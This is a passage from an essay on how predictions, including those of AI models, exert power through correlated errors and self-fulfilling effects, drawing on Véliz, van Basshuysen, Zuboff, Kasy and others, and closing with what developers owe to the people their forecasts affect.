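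Relying on one model can make a rare disaster much more likely, even if the model raises false alarms no more often than each of its users would alone. Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors and can repay 80 of them at short notice. If each depositor independently has a 5% chance of panicking and withdrawing their money in a given month, about 50 withdraw, and the chance that more than 80 do so is below one in 10,000. Now suppose they all follow a model that raises a false alarm in 5% of months. The average number of withdrawals is still 50 a month, but the bank now has a 5% chance of failing each month.

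Consulting different models may help less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. These results don't show how often users act on the shared errors together.

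The effects of shared beliefs are easier to see in older cases, such as the funds with similar strategies that failed together in August 2007. Van Basshuysen gives the example of a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which reported that economies shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of national income. Governments used the finding to justify spending cuts, and several other economists published results that agreed with it. In 2013 Thomas Herndon and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in the paper. How much the finding changed policy is hard to tell, since some governments wanted to cut spending anyway. But the agreement among economists probably made it more persuasive than a single paper would have.

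Van Basshuysen concludes that influence is a problem when it exceeds the quality of the forecast, not in itself. The influence may belong to one prominent forecaster or to a large group who all say much the same thing. This explains why an influential false alarm is worse than an equally influential warning that is well founded. But a forecaster can have too much power even if her forecasts are perfect, like the analyst who could save or ruin a bank by choosing between two correct forecasts.

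### The case that predictions are exercises of power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, retells a story about Louis XI of France, whose astrologer correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. The king reasoned that the astrologer had either murdered her to prove his accuracy or foreseen her death, and was dangerous either way. He planned to have him thrown out of a window, but first asked when the astrologer himself would die. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and the king let him live.

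The king couldn't tell insight from influence, which is the problem in the fourth premise. The astrologer's answer also protected him, true or not, as long as the king took it seriously. Véliz thinks many modern predictions work similarly. In her book *Prophecy* (2026), she calls predictions "often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge", and adds that even sincere ones can change the world. She argues that predictions about people become more accurate because somebody is determining what those people do. The extreme case is a prisoner, whose whereabouts tomorrow are easy to predict.

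In a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics The Perils of AI Predictions*, she also argues that companies and governments would have less interest in watching people if they weren't trying to predict their lives. This surveillance then makes people easier to control.

Smith and Hayek defended free markets partly on the grounds that nobody could know enough to direct them. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that large technology firms claim the same freedom without being ignorant in this way, because they have detailed records of what people do. She adds that firms which sell predictions of behaviour have a reason to shape that behaviour, because this makes their predictions more reliable. The ride-sharing platform that nudged drivers towards its own forecasts would be an example.

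The economist Maximilian Kasy is more concerned with who sets a system's goals. In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), he describes AI systems as choosing whatever scores best on an objective. Whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy behind a system can choose that objective, and Kasy wants the public to have more control over the choice.

These arguments describe a real imbalance. A lender can know a great deal about an applicant, while she may not know that it has scored her or why. It can use the score to charge her higher interest before she has done anything wrong. If the higher interest then causes her to default, the lender's record of predictions improves and her credit record gets worse.

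### Where the case goes too far

Véliz's claim about accuracy is too strong. In the Metaculus tournaments, AI systems became much better at predicting things like Tesla's deliveries, which depend on what people do, even though nobody outside could see their forecasts. They can't have improved by determining how many cars people bought. In Wisconsin, the dropout warnings identified pupils at risk quite well but barely changed who graduated. Prisoners are predictable because other people control them, but that doesn't mean other people control everyone who is predictable.

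She also writes that democracy exists only when we don't know what is going to happen, such as who will win an election. But a popular mayor may be almost certain to win a free election. The election is free because voters could remove her if they wanted to. As Hieronymi's distinction suggests, an outcome can be certain and still depend entirely on people's choices.

Some forecasters also hope to be wrong, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Prediction* points out about school warning systems. A counsellor who uses such a warning to arrange tutoring exercises some power over the pupil, but mostly by giving her more options. Véliz allows for cases like this. She encourages readers to treat predictions as invitations to defy them, and recalls that Muhammad Ali's prediction of an easy win in 1971 drove Joe Frazier to fight harder and beat him.

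Forecasters can also exercise power by keeping a forecast secret. If a regulator expects a bank to fail and says nothing, customers who could have moved their money may lose it, while anyone who hears the forecast privately can withdraw theirs first. Van Basshuysen notes that when forecasters all play down a risk, people may carry on as before even though the danger calls for a strong response. Freeing people from such forecasts could mean that predictions influence them more, which might be an improvement.

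Influence also comes in degrees. When Powermeter moved the top search result down a place, that result still got 24% of clicks, so the ranking influenced people without controlling them. But small influences on many people can add up to a large effect. A forecast that lowers turnout by one percentage point among ten million voters keeps 100,000 people at home, which could decide a close election if they mostly support the same side. The forecaster has considerable power over the result even though each voter still controls her own decision.

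A forecaster's motives don't settle whether her forecast is right. Véliz dismisses technology executives' predictions about technology as marketing. The executives have an interest in being believed, which is a good reason to look for independent evidence. But Good Judgment also had an interest in questioning the AI systems' results, and its objection was still reasonable.

### Whether predictions can be facts

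In *Prophecy*, Véliz also argues that an assertion about the future can be an estimate, a wish or a warning, but never a fact, because facts belong to the past and present and the future doesn't exist yet. Martin Cohen disputes this in *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), his review of the book in The Philosopher, arguing that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow and that the sun will rise in the east unless something drastic happens to the solar system.

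The arithmetic is a weaker counterexample than the sunrise, because its truth doesn't depend on what happens tomorrow. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about whether "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today. Some think the future is open and the statement is neither. Others think it is already true if a battle will take place, even though nobody can know this yet.

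Forecasting doesn't depend on whether there are already facts about the future. Even if there is no fact today about whether a bank will fail next month, people can score today's forecasts once the month is over and the bank has either failed or survived. So a forecast can be more than an expression of what the forecaster wants, even if it doesn't state a fact when it is made.

The claim also doesn't explain why predictions about people deserve special suspicion, since tomorrow's rain doesn't exist yet either. Véliz told Warburton, in an interview for the website Five Books, that we wouldn't naturally call a weather forecast a prophecy but might use the word for a claim that no jobs will exist in 15 years. Her better reason for treating the two differently is that predictions about society can change what people expect and therefore what they do. That argument would hold even if there were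 already facts about the future.

The uncertain status of predictions has a practical consequence in law, which Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove discuss in *The Prediction Society* (2025). Privacy laws often allow people to correct false information about themselves. A woman can show her bank statement if a lender's file wrongly records a missed payment in March, but she has nothing to show against a prediction that she will probably default next year. Matsumi and Solove also warn that predictions based on past data can hold people to old patterns, and that authorities may act against people for things they haven't done. They conclude that the law needs to treat predictions as a separate problem. This seems right, and it doesn't require any view about whether the future exists.

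### What developers owe

Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) that systems whose predictions shape outcomes create new responsibilities for the people who build, use and regulate them. They think fairness researchers have paid much attention to bias and discrimination but little to this.

One of these problems can occur without the other. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen discuss tools that help courts judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A high score might lead to a longer sentence, which could make the defendant lose his job and home and so become more likely to reoffend. If a tool did this equally to defendants of every race, it would pass many tests for racial bias while helping to cause the crimes it predicted.

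Decisions based on a forecast affect the outcomes, though developers might reply that they only supply the forecast and the court decides what to do with it. Standard statistical advice encourages this view by separating the two steps, according to *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes*. Analysts first make forecasts as accurate as possible, and then someone uses them to decide who gets what. But a forecast that a jobseeker will stay unemployed can help to keep her unemployed, and a forecast that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can lead a hospital to give him too little care. A developer who knows how customers will use a forecast can't judge its effects by its accuracy on old data.

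Developers also cannot avoid moral choices by aiming only for accuracy. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) found that, in its model, doing so could leave the people being predicted worse off. But judging a system by its consequences requires someone to decide, for example, how to weigh public health against personal freedom, which makes Kasy's question about who makes that choice unavoidable.

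Van Basshuysen suggests that scientists should answer for the quality of their forecasts and try to avoid very harmful effects, while society as a whole shares responsibility for how much power those forecasts acquire. This division suits an economist who publishes a paper and can't control who reads it, but it suits a large technology company less well because the company decides both what its model predicts and how many people see the result.

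It would be reasonable to expect such a company to at least keep records of its forecasts and, where it can do so safely, vary some of them at random to measure their effects. It could then report its influence as well as its accuracy. Regulators could sometimes check the results independently, since Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured a search engine's influence from outside the company with 85 volunteers and a browser extension.
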